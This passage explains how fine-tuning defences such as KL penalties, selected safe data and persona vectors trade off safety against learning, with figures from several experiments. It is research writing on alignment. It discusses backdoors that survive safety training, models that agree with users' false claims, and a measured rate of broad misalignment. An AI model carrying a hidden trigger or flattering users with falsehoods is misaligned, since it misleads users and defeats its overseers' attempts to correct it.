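Kaczér and colleagues consider the fall in the last column a drawback, because it shows that the penalty keeps the model from learning from the customer's data. A company might want to block harmful legal advice, but the arithmetic results show that the penalty can also block harmless learning. With selected safe data, the share of harmful legal answers was 21.73%, close to the 22.73% without a defence. Selected safe data therefore interferes less than the penalty with what customers want to teach the model, even when what they want to teach is harmful.

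The best defence also depends on the kind of training. In a small RL experiment on school maths, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a defence and to 91.3% with random safe data. It rose to 87.7% with a KL penalty of 0.1 but fell to 61.3% with a penalty of 1. Persona vectors, which had worked well in SFT, left accuracy at 66.0% at a low strength and reduced it to 38.3% at a high one.

### Staying close to a flawed model

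A KL penalty can preserve bad behaviour as well as good, because KL divergence measures the size of a change, not whether it is an improvement. If the starting model agrees with users' false claims and refuses dangerous requests, the penalty makes both behaviours harder to train away. Penalties on changes to weights and features have the same limitation.

In InstructGPT, replaying pre-training text during RL restored the model's reading ability, but apparently also its tendency to repeat falsehoods. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave true answers 31.2% of the time. RL without replay raised this to 54.6%, but with replay it was 29.7%. In the 175-billion-parameter model, replay lowered the figure much less, from 75.5% to 71.2%.

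Whether closeness helps safety depends on the starting model. A company that lets customers fine-tune a well-aligned model has good reason to keep it close to the original. A developer who is aligning a raw pre-trained model needs to change much of its behaviour, and a penalty for moving away from the starting point can get in the way. Hidden faults are a problem in both cases. Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in its input, can survive safety training. If the original model has a backdoor, keeping the fine-tuned model's outputs close to the original's could make the backdoor even harder to remove.

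Developers can reduce this problem by preserving only behaviour they have checked, for instance by replaying good answers and leaving out bad ones. Using selected safe data is a step in this direction and does not require an example of the exact fault. Kaczér and colleagues chose the data for the coding experiment using models misaligned by legal, medical and security advice, and the data still cut broad misalignment from 4.01% to 0.30%. But the method uses the original model as its standard of good behaviour, so it would not detect a fault that the original and misaligned models share.
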